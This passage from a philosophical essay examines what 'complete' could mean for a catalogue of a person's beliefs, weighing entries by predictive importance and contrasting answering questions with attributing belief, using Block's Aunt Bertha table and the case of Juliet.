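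The compiler may mean only that the catalogue contains every belief above a certain level of importance. Chalmers similarly asks for a log of the "most relevant" attitudes. The compiler could measure an entry's importance by how much worse the predictions become without it. Distinguishing between the Crab's two kinds of listener reduces the expected squared error by about 0.09 per concert, or 0.18 a year if he goes to two. A belief about where he keeps his spectacles might reduce the error by only 0.01 per waking hour, but that adds up to more than 50 a year. On this measure the spectacles matter far more than the music, and the catalogue might omit a belief that would affect one terrible decision. Nora's family, her doctor and her employer would each want a different measure, so the compiler has to say which one the catalogue uses.

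"Complete" can also mean that the catalogue is enough to answer any question put to it. It could then leave most of Nora's beliefs for the reader to derive, and "she has no opinion" would be an acceptable answer. Block's table meets this standard for questions put to Aunt Bertha in a conversation of up to an hour, and Einstein's book meets it for questions put to Einstein.

Asking what a person believes is different from asking that person a question. The difference usually matters little, since someone who would say that Paris is in France almost certainly believes it. But Juliet, the professor whose reactions don't match her sincere opinions, would say that all races are equally intelligent. A reader with a book of her brain could work out that answer, every mark she would give and every moment of surprise in her classroom, but would still have to decide whether to write that she believes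 all races are equally intelligent.
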